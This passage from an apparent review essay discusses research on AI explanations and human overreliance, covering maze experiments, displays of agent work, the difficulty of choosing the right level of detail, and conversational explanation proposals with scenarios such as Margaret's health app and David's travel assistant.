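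People also took longer to decide when given the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. They therefore spent extra time on these explanations without making better decisions.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can still help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

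They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was correct 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path. When its answer was wrong, the path always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as a highlighted path, but people have to trace them through the maze. These directions led to more overreliance than highlighting did, and no less than giving no explanation.

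In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in this group followed a wrong answer. A system that can mark its mistakes could also correct them, so real decision aids can rarely offer such marking.

People also overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit. Checking is then worth a fifth of the bonus, which is 10 cents for the larger bonus and 0.2 cents for the smaller one. At the usual pay in these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, people earn 10 cents in 30 seconds and 0.2 cents in just over half a second. Participants presumably did not calculate this, but it shows why skipping an explanation can be reasonable.

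The effort of checking may also explain why the results for the student predictions were so different. A reader can see that a line goes through a wall. But when the explanation is that a student will pass because of regular study and few absences, the reader still has to decide whether those facts are enough, which is the problem they started with.

A valid path also proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit in some other way. An agent's list of steps doesn't prove that its result is right, but people can mistake sensible-looking steps for evidence that it is. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested several ways to display the work of an agent that operates a computer. When the agent had failed, people judged its work correctly 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its process, and 65 percent with the display most focused on the outcome. One participant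 who trusted a wrong result wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People also took the most time with the outcome display, and the tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why the request doesn't reveal the right level of detail

A system could avoid much of this wasted reading if it knew how much each person needed. But someone who is mildly curious and someone about to approve a loan may both type "why?", and the system can't tell from that word what they already know, what they expected instead, or what they will do with the answer. MYCIN's developers let users set the level of detail with a number, but few did.

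People may also not realize that they need an explanation. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a workplace chatbot that displays a visual map of the information available to it. Its designers considered hiding the map until users asked for it, which several study participants also suggested. They decided to show it by default, partly because users often fail to recognize when they should verify an answer. They admit that this is overwhelming at first.

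Spillner and colleagues' results suggest offering more detail when the user disagrees with the AI. To detect disagreement, the system usually has to ask for the user's opinion first, which takes time and can make people more attached to that opinion. In the study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it.

Using the watch's own uncertainty to decide when to show an explanation has a more serious weakness. A system that is confident and wrong will hide the explanation just when the user most needs a reason to doubt it. Better confidence estimates would make this rarer, but the confident mistakes that remained would still come with the least explanation.

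In the watch study, 43 of the 44 people were interested in personalized explanations. Learning from each user's habits sounds like a more promising way to provide them, but habits are hard to interpret, since a person who skips an explanation may trust the system, be in a hurry or have found earlier explanations useless. The meal experiment showed that ratings are a poor guide too, and a system that learned from them could over time become more pleasant but less useful for catching errors.

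### Letting the user ask for more

A system could start with a short answer and let the user ask for more, instead of guessing the right length. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) propose that researchers treat the whole exchange as the explanation, including its timing, its tone and what the system does when the user is confused.

Mathur and Desai illustrate this with scenarios based on earlier research. In one, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, that it has noticed something she should discuss with her doctor. She asks what she said to prompt this. The app replies by listing fatigue on five of the last seven days, average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication score of 61 percent. Margaret reads the reply twice, puts the phone down and never mentions it to the doctor. Mathur and Desai suggest that the app could have spread the information over several turns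 and invited questions along the way.

In another scenario, an AI tutor gives a student called Kimi the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times. Kimi is misreading which term to isolate, so repeating the explanation doesn't help. A human tutor would notice the pattern and ask what Kimi thought had gone wrong.

The advantage of the proposal is that a follow-up question contains information that the first "why?" did not. If Margaret asked whether 142 was dangerous, the app could explain that number and leave out the rest. But in the scenario, she asks nothing further. A system that waited for questions would help her no more than the list did, and one that offered another explanation unprompted would again have to guess what she needs.

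Conversation also takes time. Users of Explanation Navigator, the chatbot that corrected misreadings of credit scores, spent about seven minutes with it. That may be acceptable for a loan decision, but it is too long for a recommendation on a watch.

Mathur and Desai did not run an experiment, and the available evidence is mixed. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 306 people making loan decisions and compared a chatbot with a dashboard that offered the same kinds of explanation. The chatbot slightly improved understanding and trust, but people overrelied on the AI with both, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that exploring explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the system.

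Mathur and Desai recognize a related danger in their third scenario. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a particular destination. The assistant replies that he had mentioned traveling with a child and liking the outdoors, so it prioritized family-friendly parks. He is satisfied but can't tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reasons together afterwards.

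Asking more questions like these would mostly get David more of the same kind of text. The assistant would have to rerun the request without mentioning the child to find out whether that detail had made a difference, which would make David wait longer for the reply.
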